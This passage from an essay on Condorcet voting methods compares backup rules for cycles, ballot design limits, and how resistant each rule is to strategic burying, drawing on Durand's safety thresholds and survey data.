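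The ballot design also limits which backup rules can be used. Foley and Maskin like the idea of asking voters directly about each pairing among three candidates, so that election-night reports need only three totals. Those totals are enough for any rule based on margins, but Condorcet–Hare and Foley and Maskin's own diversity score would require officials to reconstruct a ranking from each ballot.

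### Does the choice matter if cycles are rare?

Foley and Maskin write that the choice of backup rule "isn't particularly crucial", except perhaps because of strategic voting. Much of this comparison supports them. A rule can violate immunity to spoilers, resolvability or positive involvement only in an election that has no Condorcet winner, or that had none until extra voters joined. Researchers have found two such elections among hundreds in the United States. If a legislature expects people to vote honestly, adopting a Condorcet method matters far more than which one it adopts.

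Strategic voting is a large exception, however, because the backup rule affects voters' incentives before anyone knows whether there will be a cycle. If a losing candidate's supporters are considering burying the Condorcet winner to create a cycle, they need to know whom the rule would then elect. In the German survey data, Condorcet–Hare resisted manipulation far more often than Black's method, although the two rules elect the same candidate whenever honest ballots produce a Condorcet winner.

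Durand gives conditions under which a Condorcet winner is safe from any group of strategic voters. With three candidates, the winner is safe if enough voters rank them first. Suppose 55 of 100 voters prefer the Condorcet winner to the strongest rival. Under Condorcet–Hare, 34 first choices guarantee the winner's safety, while the smallest-loss rule and total vote runoff require 46 for the same guarantee. Only a majority of first choices makes the winner safe under every possible backup rule, and Black's method needs that majority in some elections where the smallest-loss rule does not. The backup rule can therefore matter whenever nobody has a majority of first choices.

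In Durand's model, a rule is safe once a large enough share of voters hold the same ranking. For the smallest-loss rule, that share stays at one in seven as candidates are added. For total vote runoff, it rises from one in seven with three candidates to one in five with five. For any rule that elects the candidate with the most wins, it is one in four once there are five candidates, however the rule breaks ties. Holliday's rule is easy to explain, but with five candidates it is as vulnerable as Black's method.

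Strategic voting can still change the winner under Condorcet–Hare. According to *The Australian Vote* (2025), whenever instant runoff would pass over a Condorcet winner, a change to some ballots can create a cycle without altering anyone's first choice. With three candidates, supporters of the instant runoff winner can always create this cycle by ranking the Condorcet winner last, and Condorcet–Hare then elects their favourite. Condorcet–Hare scores well because this situation was rare in the surveys, but it did occur in Alaska in August 2022.

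The evidence that cycles are rare comes from elections in which burying a rival brought little or no benefit. A backup rule that rewards burying may therefore decide the winner more often than that evidence suggests, though none of this proves that people would vote strategically.
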